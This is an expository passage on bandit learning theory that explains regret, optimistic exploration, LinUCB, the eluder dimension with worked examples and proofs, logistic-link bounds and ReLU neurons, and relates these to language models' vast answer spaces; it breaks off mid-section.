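# Learning by trial in very large action spaces: the eluder dimension, the decision-estimation coefficient and language models

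## How trial and error corrects wrong estimates, and what it costs

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose rewards it can discover only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, trace the problem to Thompson's work on clinical trials and credit Robbins with the modern formulation. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment sees how the patient responds to it, but not how the same patient would have responded to the others. The learner is an algorithm in the same position, and the theory concerns how much reward it must give up before it knows enough to choose well.

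With ten treatments and thousands of patients, a learner can try every treatment many times. This report is about problems where the possible actions far outnumber the trials anyone could run. A language model's possible answers to a question are the most extreme example in current use. Trial and error can work in these problems only if the learner can learn something about untried actions from the outcome of one it tried.

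### The problem, round by round

A contextual bandit runs for T rounds. In each round, the learner observes a context x, such as a patient's medical history. It then picks one action a from the action space, the set of all K available actions, and observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that action only. Rewards are noisy, so f⋆(x, a) denotes the average reward of action a in context x. For a language model, the prompt is the context, a complete answer is the action, and the answer's score is the reward.

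Regret measures how well the learner does. It is the reward lost, summed over rounds, compared with always taking the best action for the context at hand:

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ f⋆(xₜ, a) − f⋆(xₜ, aₜ) ]

Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds cannot exceed T. A learner that loses a tenth of a point in every round has regret 0.1T and is not improving. A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

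A doctor may never see two patients with the same medical history, so a separate tally of rewards for every pair of context and action would stay mostly empty. The learner therefore works with a model class F, the set of reward functions it considers possible. F might contain, for example, all linear functions of some measurements, or every function that a certain neural network can express. The learner fits a member of F to the data and uses it to predict rewards it has not seen. Most of the theory assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward function f⋆ belongs to F. Under that assumption more data can only help, though it helps directly only for the actions the learner tries.

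A greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward. An optimistic learner considers every function in F that fits the data so far, up to noise. It gives each action an upper bound, the highest reward that any of these functions assigns to it, and takes the action with the highest upper bound. If f⋆ is among these functions, the chosen action's upper bound is at least as high as the best action's true reward. So either the chosen action's reward is close to the best action's, or it is well below the upper bound and the learner gains information. The loss in a round is then at most the chosen action's confidence width, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards that these functions assign to it.

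### An overrated action and an underrated one

Suppose a doctor has three treatments with true average rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The doctor's starting estimates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.35, and each counts as much as one observation. There is no noise, so every trial returns the treatment's true average. The doctor is greedy, which means always choosing the treatment with the highest current estimate.

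| Treatment | True reward | Starting estimate | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Treatment 1 has the highest estimate, so the doctor gives it, observes 0.4 and lowers the estimate to 0.65. This is still the highest, so the doctor tries it again. The estimate falls to 0.57, below that of treatment 2, and the doctor switches. Two rounds have corrected the overestimate enough to stop it doing harm. But treatment 2 performs exactly as the doctor expects, so the doctor never has a reason to switch again. Treatment 3 is not retried, and its estimate stays at 0.35. Over 1,000 rounds the regret is 200.4, nearly all of it from the 998 rounds spent on the second-best treatment.

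Suppose the doctor now adds an optimistic bonus of 0.6/√n to each estimate, where n is the number of observations behind it. The bonus for a neglected treatment stays large while the others shrink, so treatment 3 has the highest total in the fifth round, and its estimate rises once the doctor tries it. The doctor can choose treatment 1 in at most four rounds and treatment 2 in at most eight, so the regret never exceeds 3.2, however long the doctor practises.

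When rewards are noisy, a greedy learner can easily get stuck on a worse action. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, one action always pays 1/2, and another pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each once and is greedy from then on. With probability 1/4, the better action returns 0 on its only trial, and the learner never goes back to it. The expected loss therefore grows with the number of rounds T, as T/16.

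Organisation theorists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, following Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). It can occur even if the learner never abandons an option altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average is −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7 per cent of such learners end up below zero, because ten new draws dilute a lucky start much more than one new draw dilutes an unlucky one.

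Exploration does not remove the downward bias in estimates. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that under a wide family of selection rules, including greedy and optimistic ones, the average observed reward of every option is, in expectation, at or below its true value. The rules differ in which options they leave underestimated, which matters because underestimating a bad option does little harm. In the paper's simulations, the bias for the best option soon vanished under an optimistic rule, but under the greedy rule it stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

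*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when a greedy learner can get stuck, for finite model classes. It can happen when the class contains a decoy, which is another reward function that gives the correct value for its own best action, although that action is in truth inferior. In the example above, treatment 2 is a decoy's best action if the doctor thinks 0.6 could be the highest value of any treatment. If the doctor knew that some treatment had a value of 0.8, a steady 0.6 would show that treatment 2 was not the best, and the greedy learner would switch. When a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample per action has a positive, though possibly tiny, chance of choosing the decoy's best action forever. When none exists, any reasonable algorithm succeeds in the long run. Decoys are common, and without contexts, greedy choice fails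 on almost every problem with linear rewards. It can succeed when contexts vary enough, because the changes lead the learner to try different actions without intending to explore.

Trial and error corrects wrong estimates only if new rewards keep coming in. A learned scorer that is frozen will keep overrating the same answer however often it is used. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and Fu, 2019) examines a similar problem in learners limited to a fixed set of past experience.

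### The argument for self-correction

The hope that trial and error will correct a learner even in a huge action space rests on five premises:

1. The learner chooses the actions it overrates.
2. The feedback it then sees is the true reward, perhaps with noise, and not another estimate.
3. One observation corrects the estimates for many other actions too.
4. The true reward function lies in the model class.
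5. The surprises that remain are few compared with the trials available.

Greedy and optimistic learners satisfy the first condition by construction, as long as they can find the action with the highest estimate or the highest upper bound. This is easy with three treatments. But a language model samples answers from its own distribution instead of searching through all of them, so an overrated answer that it almost never samples can stay overrated. Coverage (how much probability the model gives to the answers that matter) is therefore a separate question.

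The requirement of true rewards is easier to overlook. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term "corrective feedback" for what happened to treatment 1, and shows that Q-learning, a popular family of methods, can lack it. In tasks with many steps, Q-learning trains its estimate for each step towards the immediate reward plus its own estimate of what comes afterwards. If the later estimate is wrong, the learner can go on learning the wrong value for the earlier step, however often it visits that step. In the paper's experiments, the error sometimes grew in the states that the learner visited most, whereas in a bandit with true rewards it shrank there. The paper also constructs tasks with 2ᴴ states and two actions on which Q-learning needs a number of updates exponential in H, even when it has every possible transition to learn from. These results count against any method described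 as trial and error that scores its trials with a model's own guesses, but not against bandits as such.

Realizability is an assumption, and it is often doubtful for real reward functions. The size of the action space matters only for the two premises about carry-over and the number of surprises. Removing them is the quickest way to see how much they contribute.

### When actions have nothing in common

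When K actions are unrelated, trying one reveals nothing about the others. The average of n noisy rewards from an action differs from the true mean by about 1/√n, and an optimistic learner loses at most about that much on its nth trial of the action. Over n trials of one action, these losses add up to about 2√n. The total over all K actions is largest when the learner divides its T trials evenly among them, which gives about K × 2√(T/K), or 2√(KT).

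Foster and Rakhlin prove that an optimistic algorithm achieves regret of order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, and that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order. This is a good guarantee when K is moderate. With 10,000 actions and a million rounds, √(KT) is 100,000, ignoring constants. That is an average loss of 0.1 per round, and the average keeps falling as the number of rounds grows. A cruder learner, which usually picks the action with the best estimate but picks at random in a small share of rounds, has a guarantee of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 215,000 for the same numbers.

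The guarantee is empty when the number of actions K exceeds the number of rounds T, because √(KT) then exceeds T, the largest possible regret. With a million actions and 10,000 rounds, for example, √(KT) is again 100,000, but a learner that got every round wrong could lose only 10,000. A tighter proof would not solve this problem, because a learner with far fewer trials than actions must leave most actions untried, and if those have nothing in common with the ones it tried, it knows nothing about them.

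### A needle among K actions

In ordinary prediction, a small model class helps. A learner that has narrowed the possibilities to a short list of reward functions needs only a few examples to pick out the right one. The number of examples needed grows with log |F|, the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, and doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

Foster and Rakhlin give a short counterexample for bandits. One unknown action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 1/2. The class has K members, one for each action that might be the best, so specifying the true one takes only log₂ K bits, or 10 bits for K = 1,024. A learner allowed to ask which half of the remaining actions contains the best one would find it after ten questions.

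A bandit learner cannot ask such a question. It can only try an action, and a reward of 1/2 rules out only that one of the 1,024 actions. Even without noise, the search takes about 512 trials on average and 1,023 in the worst case. The first trial yields about a hundredth of a bit of information on average. Each miss adds half a point of regret, so the regret accumulated before the learner finds the best action grows in proportion to K. If T is much smaller than K, the learner probably never finds it.

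Realizability holds here, the feedback is exact, and there is no decoy in the sense of Slivkins and colleagues, since a reward of 1/2 proves that an action is not the best. A greedy learner that believes the needle is at action 7 tries action 7, sees 1/2 and drops the belief. The learner corrects every wrong belief it tests, but each trial corrects the estimate for only one of the K actions.

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) contrasts an older version of this example with supervised learning. A learner that only has to predict the rewards of randomly drawn actions does very well by always answering "1/2", which is wrong for just one action in K. But that is the action a learner has to find when it chooses actions itself.

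Amin, Kearns and Syed (2011), in *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension*, named a measure after this picture and used it to analyse how many queries it takes to find the maximum of an unknown function from a known finite class. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* proves that no combinatorial dimension, meaning roughly a count of the patterns that the functions in a class can form, determines which classes a bandit learner can learn, even among finite ones. It also shows that computation can be an obstacle even when few trials are needed, by giving a class in which two queries are enough to find the best action, yet no algorithm can do so in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

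K is extremely large for language models. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of exactly 20 tokens, or about a sentence, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers to a single prompt. Specifying one of them takes about 332 bits. If only one answer earned a reward, finding it would take on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ trials, and a machine that had scored a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10²⁷. Most of these strings are gibberish, and a trained model hardly ever produces them, but it learned to avoid them in its earlier training rather than by trying answers and having them scored.

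### Why contexts are easier than actions

Contexts can be as numerous as answers, and bandit theory handles them well. Suppose there are 10 treatments, a million distinct medical histories and a million rounds. Running a separate bandit for each history gives a regret bound of order √(10 × 10⁶ × 10⁶), or about 3 million, which is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds. The best general methods for contextual bandits have regret of order √(KT log |F|), where K is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds and F is the class of candidate functions. This bound does not depend on the number of contexts. With a billion candidate functions, it is about 14,000, or 0.014 points per round. However, it still grows with the square root of the number of actions.

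The learner chooses its actions, but its contexts come from outside, and it has to do well only on the ones that come. Suppose the needle were a context: one of K types of patient, for whom the usual treatment fails. If such patients are rare, the learner loses little reward by not knowing about them, because it can make the mistake only when one arrives. If they are common, each visit is another chance to learn. Either way, the learner gets to experiment on the same contexts where it loses reward. When the needle is an action, the learner loses half a point in every round that it doesn't know which action is the needle. It gets no evidence about the needle until it happens to pick it, so a model can fit everything the learner has tried and still be wrong about the best action.

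*Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (Zhu, Foster and colleagues, 2022) reports that general-purpose methods for neural networks and other flexible models need data in proportion to the number of actions, K, and can get worse when duplicate actions are added. For some model classes, no method avoids this dependence on K. Zhu and colleagues avoid it by also assuming that each action is described by d known numbers and that the reward is linear in them. Their regret bound then depends on d and not on K, and their experiments went up to millions of actions.

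## The eluder dimension: how often a plausible estimate can be wrong

Zhu and colleagues handle millions of actions by assuming that rewards are linear in d known numbers. Linear rewards are the simplest case in which the learner can use the outcome of one action to learn about others. The proof for this case shows which step removes the dependence on the number of actions, and the eluder dimension extends that proof to other model classes.

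### Linear rewards

A feature map φ turns each action into a list of d numbers. For a treatment, these might be the doses of d different drugs. The reward is linear if

f⋆(a) = ⟨θ⋆, φ(a)⟩ = θ⋆₁φ₁(a) + … + θ⋆_dφ_d(a)

The learner knows φ but not the d weights in θ⋆. Here a stands for an action together with its context, so a new context only changes which actions are available. The vectors φ(a) and θ⋆ have length at most 1.

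Without noise, the learner could try d actions with linearly independent features, solve d equations for the d weights, and calculate the reward of every other action, however many there are. With noise, it can't solve for the weights exactly, so it keeps the set of all weights consistent with the data.

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, construct such a confidence set for any model class F. The learner first finds the least-squares estimate f̂ₜ, the member of F with the smallest total squared error on the rewards so far. The confidence set Fₜ then contains every function whose predictions for the actions already tried stay close to those of f̂ₜ. For a finite class and rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is

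Σ_{i<t} (f(aᵢ) − f̂ₜ(aᵢ))² ≤ 2 log(|F|/δ)

where δ is the accepted probability that f⋆ ever falls outside the set. The right-hand side does not grow with the number of rounds, which may seem surprising. Compare f⋆ with a wrong function f. In each round, the squared error of f is larger on average, by (f(aᵢ) − f⋆(aᵢ))². Noise can mask this excess, but the contribution of the noise is proportional to the gap between f and f⋆, so its total grows only like the square root of the accumulated excess. Once the squared gaps add up to a few multiples of log(1/δ), f is very unlikely to fit better than f⋆ by luck. Ruling out such luck for all |F| functions at once turns log(1/δ) into log(|F|/δ). For an infinite class, the learner counts functions only up to a fine resolution, and the logarithm of that count (the covering number) takes the place of log |F|. For linear functions it is about d log(1/resolution).

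The optimistic rule for linear rewards is known as LinUCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It keeps a matrix

Vₜ = I + Σ_{i<t} φ(aᵢ)φ(aᵢ)ᵀ

which records how far the past actions have pointed in each direction of feature space. In each round, LinUCB takes the action with the highest value of

⟨θ̂ₜ, φ(a)⟩ + b √(φ(a)ᵀ Vₜ⁻¹ φ(a))

The first term is the estimated reward and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. With the confidence set above, b² = 2 log(|F|/δ) + 4 is large enough. If every action has its own feature, the square root equals 1/√(n + 1) after n trials of the action, so the bonus has nearly the same form as the doctor's 0.6/√n. When actions share features, trying one action also shrinks the bonus for similar actions.

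### Where the number of actions drops out

Write uₜ for φ(aₜ)ᵀVₜ⁻¹φ(aₜ), the squared uncertainty of the action chosen in round t. By the optimism argument, the loss in that round is at most the confidence width, which is at most 2b√uₜ. The elliptic potential lemma limits the total:

Σₜ uₜ ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d)

The weights that remain plausible fill an ellipsoid, and its volume shrinks as the determinant of Vₜ grows. The proof follows this determinant.

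1. Trying action aₜ multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + uₜ. An uncertain action therefore shrinks the ellipsoid a lot, and a familiar one hardly changes it.
2. Each uₜ lies between 0 and 1, and in that range u ≤ 2 log(1 + u). So the sum of the uₜ is at most twice the logarithm of the final determinant.
3. The determinant is the product of d eigenvalues. Their sum starts at d and grows by at most 1 per round, so it never exceeds d + T. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which gives at most (1 + T/d)^d. Twice the logarithm of this is the bound.

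The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns a bound on the sum of the uₜ into one on the sum of their square roots, so

Regret(T) ≤ 2b √(2dT log(1 + T/d))

This argument does not use the number of actions K. For the class of all linear functions, b² is of order d log T, and the regret is of order d√T up to logarithms. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives corresponding bounds for a learner that samples from its beliefs, which are √(KT log T) for K actions with no assumed relationship and d√T log T for linear rewards. If only s of the d weights are nonzero, a suitable method improves the linear bound to about √(sdT).

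With a million unrelated actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound was 100,000, which is useless. If the rewards are linear in 10 features, d√T is 1,000, or a tenth of a point per round. With ten million actions, the bound for unrelated actions would rise to about 316,000, while d√T would still be 1,000.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are not small. Suppose each of the ten weights can take 1,000 values, so F has 10³⁰ members, and let δ be 1 per cent. Then b is about 12 and the full bound is about 29,000, which exceeds the 10,000 rounds. The bound falls below T only when T is a little more than 100,000. So the proof guarantees that regret does not depend on the number of actions, but not that 10,000 rounds are enough.

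### The definition

The proof for linear rewards uses directions and volumes, which a general model class lacks, but only to show that the learner cannot keep choosing actions about which it is very uncertain. Russo and Van Roy define a dimension that directly measures how long the learner can do this. The name comes from their image of a politician trying to elude reporters. She hides her true position for as long as she can, but each thing she tells them must not follow from what she said before. The dimension is the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

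Formally, fix a scale ε > 0. An action a is ε-dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of functions f, f′ in F that satisfies

√( Σᵢ (f(aᵢ) − f′(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfies f(a) − f′(a) ≤ ε. In other words, two functions that nearly agree on the earlier actions must nearly agree on a as well. Otherwise a is ε-independent of them. The eluder dimension of F at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-independent of all those before it. Allowing any larger ε′ ensures that the dimension never rises as the scale becomes coarser.

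If the condition required exact linear independence, the eluder dimension would be the ordinary dimension of a vector space. The scale makes the definition usable for noisy data and nonlinear functions. The definition sums the squared disagreements on earlier actions, so many small disagreements can together be large enough to detect from the data.

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a later version that compares one function with the truth. It is the length m of the longest sequence for which there are functions f₁, …, f_m in F such that, for every i,

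|fᵢ(aᵢ) − f⋆(aᵢ)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (fᵢ(aⱼ) − f⋆(aⱼ))² ≤ ε²

with the worst case taken over f⋆ in F and over scales of at least ε. Each fᵢ is an estimate that fits the truth on everything tried so far and is still wrong about the next action. This is all a regret proof needs, because an optimistic learner loses reward only when its upper bound for the chosen action lies above the truth.

The one-function version is never larger than the original pair version. In a class of 100 functions, it is at most 99, because a function that has been wrong about one action no longer fits and cannot be used again. The pair version can be as large as 4,950, the number of distinct pairs. For most classes in the literature, the two versions give bounds of the same order. The proof below uses pairs because a confidence width is a gap between two functions.

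### Four classes by hand

The dimension is K for K unrelated actions, meaning that F contains every function from those actions to rewards between 0 and 1. Each new action is independent of the others, because two functions can agree on all the others and differ on the new one. The dimension cannot be larger than K because a repeated action depends on itself, since two functions that nearly agree on it the first time also nearly agree on it the second time.

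The needle example has only K functions, but its eluder dimension is K − 1. Russo and Van Roy use a version of it to show why the measures of supervised learning are too weak. The best known of these, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, treats an action as dependent on others if *some* possible outcome on those others would restrict its value. Hitting the needle would settle the value of every other action, so the VC dimension is 1. But a learner cannot rely on hitting it. The eluder dimension therefore treats an action as dependent only if the earlier observations determine its value, whatever those observations are.

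Linear functions of d features have eluder dimension of order d log(1/ε). The logarithm appears even with a single feature. Suppose the reward is θ times the action a, the true slope θ is 0, and the scale ε is 0.1. The actions are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, in that order, and the corresponding candidate slopes are 0.88, 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11.

| Action | Candidate slope | Error on this action | Root of summed squared errors on earlier actions |
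|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.063 |

Every candidate is off by more than 0.1 on its own action but fits the earlier ones to within 0.1. A weak action gives only a rough estimate of the slope, and an action twice as strong doubles the remaining error. So there are four surprises in one dimension, and halving the scale adds roughly one more. Li and colleagues repeat this construction in each of the d directions to show that the eluder dimension is at least of order d log(1/ε). The upper bound uses the determinant argument again. Each independent action multiplies the determinant by at least 3/2, so the determinant grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but the eigenvalue bound lets it grow only polynomially. With ten features and a scale of 0.1, the construction gives a lower bound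 of 40, and the explicit upper bound from Li and colleagues is about 370.

Threshold functions can describe the response to n doses of a drug. The function fᵢ gives reward 1 from dose i upwards and 0 below it, and f_{n+1} gives 0 everywhere. In this example the drug does not work, so f_{n+1} is the true function. If we test the doses in increasing order, f_k agrees with every result before dose k, since it predicts 0 for all lower doses, but wrongly predicts 1 for dose k. This happens n times, so the dimension is n. If we test the highest dose first, a single trial rules out every false function.

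Long needle sequences and long threshold sequences are the two basic sources of a large eluder dimension, at least for functions with only two values. Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of length m contains a needle or threshold sequence of length at least log₄ m. They link every pair of steps and colour the link according to whether the function from the earlier step agrees with the truth on the later action. Ramsey's theorem then guarantees a group of at least log₄ m steps whose links all have the same colour. If the functions always agree with the truth on later actions, the group behaves like a set of needles, and if they never do, it behaves like a set of thresholds. For a sequence of a million steps, this guarantees only about ten steps of one type.

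The eluder dimension can be small even when the rewards have no simple linear form. Low-degree polynomials have one, because they are linear once each product of variables counts as a feature, but parity functions do not. For parity functions, an action is a string of d signs, and the reward is the product of the signs in some unknown subset of positions. With 20 signs, there are more than a million actions and as many functions, but Li and colleagues show that the dimension is at most 20, because the functions are linear in arithmetic modulo 2. Writing the same class as an increasing function of a weighted sum would take at least 1,023 features.

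### Counting the surprises

The main theorem of Russo and Van Roy limits how often the chosen action can have a large confidence width. Let β² be the largest sum of squared differences, over the actions already tried, between any two functions in the confidence set. Both functions lie within √(2 log(|F|/δ)) of the least-squares estimate, so they lie within twice that distance of each other, and β² is at most 8 log(|F|/δ). Let D be the eluder dimension at scale α. Then, over any number of rounds,

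number of rounds with width above α ≤ (β²/α² + 1) × D

The proof compares a lower limit and an upper limit on how many separate groups of earlier actions a wide action can depend on.

1. *A wide action depends on few groups.* Suppose the width at aₜ exceeds α. Then the confidence set contains two functions that differ by more than α at aₜ. If aₜ is α-dependent on some group of earlier actions, these two functions must also disagree on that group, with squared differences that sum to more than α². If aₜ depends on N groups with no actions in common, the total exceeds Nα². But the total is at most β², so N is less than β²/α².

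2. *In a long sequence, some action depends on many groups.* Take any sequence of τ actions and set up N empty bins, where N is the largest whole number with ND < τ. Go through the sequence and put each action into a bin whose contents it is independent of. The contents of a bin form a sequence in which every action is independent of its predecessors, so no bin can hold more than D actions. The bins hold at most ND actions in total, which is fewer than τ. Some action must therefore fit into no bin, and that action depends on all N groups. By the choice of N, this is at least τ/D − 1 groups.

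3. *Together these limit τ.* Apply step 2 to the sequence of wide actions alone. Some wide action depends on at least τ/D − 1 groups, and by step 1 it depends on fewer than β²/α². So τ is at most (β²/α² + 1)D.

Without noise, β is 0 and the count is at most D, so each independent surprise happens once. With noise, the learner may need about β²/α² observations of each kind before it can tell two functions apart at precision α.

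To obtain regret, sort the widths of the chosen actions from largest to smallest. If the k-th largest exceeds α, at least k rounds have a width above α, so k ≤ (β²/α² + 1)D. Solving for α shows that the k-th largest width is at most β√(D/(k − D)) once k is larger than D. The first D widths are at most 1 each, and the rest add up to at most 2β√(DT). Taking D at the very fine scale 1/T², where the widths left out sum to at most 1/T, gives

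Regret(T) ≤ 1/T + D + 2β√(DT)

For a finite class, the main term is about 5.7 √(D T log(|F|/δ)). For linear functions, D and the logarithm of the covering number are each of order d log T, so the main term is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors.

Russo and Van Roy prove a matching bound for Thompson sampling, which draws a reward function at random from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that is best under it. This bound holds on average over the learner's prior beliefs. The learner does not have to compute a confidence set, which helps because finding the optimistic action can be extremely hard for a general class.

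### What the count does and does not guarantee

The theorem limits the number of rounds in which a function that fits all earlier data could still be off by more than α on the chosen action. With a billion candidate functions, a dimension of 10 and δ at 1 per cent, the width can exceed 0.5 in at most about 8,100 rounds and 0.1 in at most about 203,000. These limits do not depend on the number of actions or the length of the run. However, they are large even for a dimension of only 10, so they are of little use to a learner with few trials.

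The surprises may come late in the run. The count also doesn't cover actions the learner never chooses, whose widths can stay large forever. This doesn't harm an optimistic learner, because it skips an action only when that action's upper bound is no higher than the upper bound of the action it chooses.

The counting argument holds however the learner chooses, even for a greedy learner such as the doctor who settled on the second-best treatment and saw no surprises after the first two rounds. Few surprises mean low regret only if the learner chooses so that a loss comes with a surprise, as an optimistic learner does.

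The dimension is a worst case over sequences, and a learner may never encounter the worst one. In the dosing example the dimension is n, but the problem is trivial because the highest dose is always at least as good as any other. An optimistic learner that breaks ties in favour of high doses loses nothing. One that favours low doses works its way up from the bottom, and if only the highest dose works, it loses a point on each lower dose it tries.

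Optimism can also perform badly when no tie-breaking rule would help. Suppose there are N types of patient and two treatments. The standard treatment actually gives everyone a reward of 1/2, and the alternative gives 0. But for each type, F also contains a function in which the alternative gives 1 to that type alone and the standard treatment gives it 0. Whenever a new type arrives, the alternative has the higher upper bound, so the learner tries it and loses 1/2. With a million types that each come once, the regret is 500,000. The best general methods for contextual bandits try the alternative on only a small share of patients, and their √(KT log |F|) guarantee is about 5,300 here, ignoring constants. So a large eluder dimension means that this proof fails, and perhaps that optimism performs badly, but it does not mean that the problem is hard.

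Russo and Van Roy explain that the dimension measures how far one can infer an action's reward from the rewards of others, while the log-size term measures how hard it is to keep the confidence set valid at every action simultaneously. The product of the two can overstate the difficulty. For K unrelated actions, the dimension is K and the logarithm of the covering number is also of order K, so the general bound is about K√T. The direct argument for unrelated actions gave √(KT). With 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the general bound is about a million, which guarantees nothing, and the direct bound is about 32,000.

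### When the link function is flat

Many rewards are probabilities, such as the chance that a treatment works, and a linear function can leave the range from 0 to 1. A generalized linear model passes the weighted sum through an increasing link function g:

f(a) = g(⟨θ, φ(a)⟩)

The usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

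Let r be the ratio between the largest and smallest slopes of g over the relevant range. Russo and Van Roy show that the eluder dimension is at most of order r²d log(1/ε), and the regret is of order rd√T up to logarithms. The factor r² in the dimension comes from the determinant argument. Where g is flat, two very different weight vectors predict almost the same reward, so an action there hardly separates them, and they can still disagree widely about a later action where g is steep. Each independent action is therefore guaranteed to multiply the determinant by at least 1 + 1/(2r²), instead of at least 3/2, so the sequence can be about r² times as long.

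For the logistic function, r grows exponentially with the range of the weighted sum. If the sum varies between −5 and 5, r is about 38 and r² about 1,400. If it varies between −10 and 10, r is about 5,500. The bound is infinite if the link function is exactly flat somewhere, as in the ReLU neurons of the next section.

Work on logistic bandits suggests that this penalty comes from the analysis. Where the curve is flat, outcomes are nearly certain, so there is less noise. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) traces how the bounds changed. Let κ be the inverse of the smallest slope. Early regret bounds were of order κ√T. Later ones, for linear models inside a logistic link, improved to √(T/κ), so a flatter curve lowers the bound. The later proofs relied on the linear structure, and it was unclear whether an analysis based on the eluder dimension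 could match their bounds.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that it cannot do so in its usual form. They study costs instead of rewards, and want a bound whose main term scales with √(Tη⋆), where η⋆ is the average cost of the best action. The main term would be about 12 times smaller if the best treatment failed in 0.67 per cent of cases, as it can when the weighted sum goes down to −5. But they prove that for some generalized linear models the eluder dimension grows exponentially with the range S of the weighted sum, which cancels the gain. This settles how the dimension grows but has little bearing on models in use, because with the theorem's constants the logistic lower bound exceeds the number of features only when S is in the hundreds, where the slope of the curve is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

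Their remedy is the localised eluder dimension, which counts only sequences at scales between ε and a ceiling σ and measures disagreement by a loss function suited to the model instead of by squared differences. If σ is small enough, of order 1/κ, any function that counts as fitting the earlier data must be very close to the true function on that data, and the slope of the link function is nearly the same for both. The dimension is then of order d log(1/ε), with no factor for the flatness of the link function.

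Surprises above the ceiling still happen, and the proof counts them separately, much as above. There are at most about β/σ of them for each unit of dimension, where β is now the width of the confidence set measured by the loss. With σ near 1/κ, this limit is proportional to κ, but each surprise adds at most 1 to the regret and their number does not grow with √T. For the logistic model, the main term of the regret bound is of order d√(Tη⋆), up to logarithms and a factor that depends mildly on S. The factor eˢ appears only in a lower-order term, which grows no faster than a power of log T.

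That term can dominate for a very long time. With ten features, S = 5, δ = 0.01 and the unspecified constant in the bound set to 1, it exceeds two billion after a million rounds. The improvement is therefore theoretical and applies to horizons far longer than those of most experiments.

The January 2026 text of this result is a corrected version, in which Bakhtiari and colleagues revise a definition and thank Marc Abeille for finding a serious error in an earlier version. In September 2026, Abeille and his co-authors wrote that for generalized linear models the localised approach leaves a term that is linear in T, which would make the bound useless. They cite the 2025 publication, and the logistic bound in the corrected version has no such term, so their objection either concerns the earlier argument or implies a gap in the new proof.

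Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose an alternative for learners that see only which of two actions a person prefers. Their "locally sensitive" eluder dimension includes the slope of the logistic curve in its definition, so it needs no ceiling. Rewards between −5 and 5 already give a κ above 22,000, but here too κ appears only in a lower-order term. The main term depends instead on the slope at the best choice. When a learner compares two actions close to the best, the difference in their rewards is close to zero, where the logistic curve is steepest.

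## Nonlinear reward models with a very large eluder dimension

For a link function that is flat somewhere, the bound on the eluder dimension is infinite. That alone does not prove that the dimension is large, but for the best-known flat link it is. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so relu(z) = max(z, 0). Many neural networks consist of such units, and a single one computes

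f(a) = relu(⟨θ, a⟩ − b)

where a is a list of d numbers describing the action, θ is a list of d weights and b is the offset. Li and colleagues and, independently, Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the eluder dimension of this class grows exponentially with d, although the class has only d + 1 parameters. There are exponentially long sequences of actions in which some neuron fits every earlier reward and is still wrong about the next one.

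### Hills on a sphere

Suppose the actions are the points of the unit sphere and the true reward is zero everywhere. For any point u on the sphere, the neuron with θ = u and b = 1 − ε outputs ε at u and zero wherever the inner product with u is at most 1 − ε. So its output is positive only in a small region around u.

We can place many such hills on the sphere, far enough apart that none reaches the top of another, and try the tops one by one. Every trial returns zero. Before each trial, the neuron whose hilltop will be tried next fits all the earlier rewards but is off by ε on the next one. The eluder dimension at a scale just below ε is therefore at least the number of hills.

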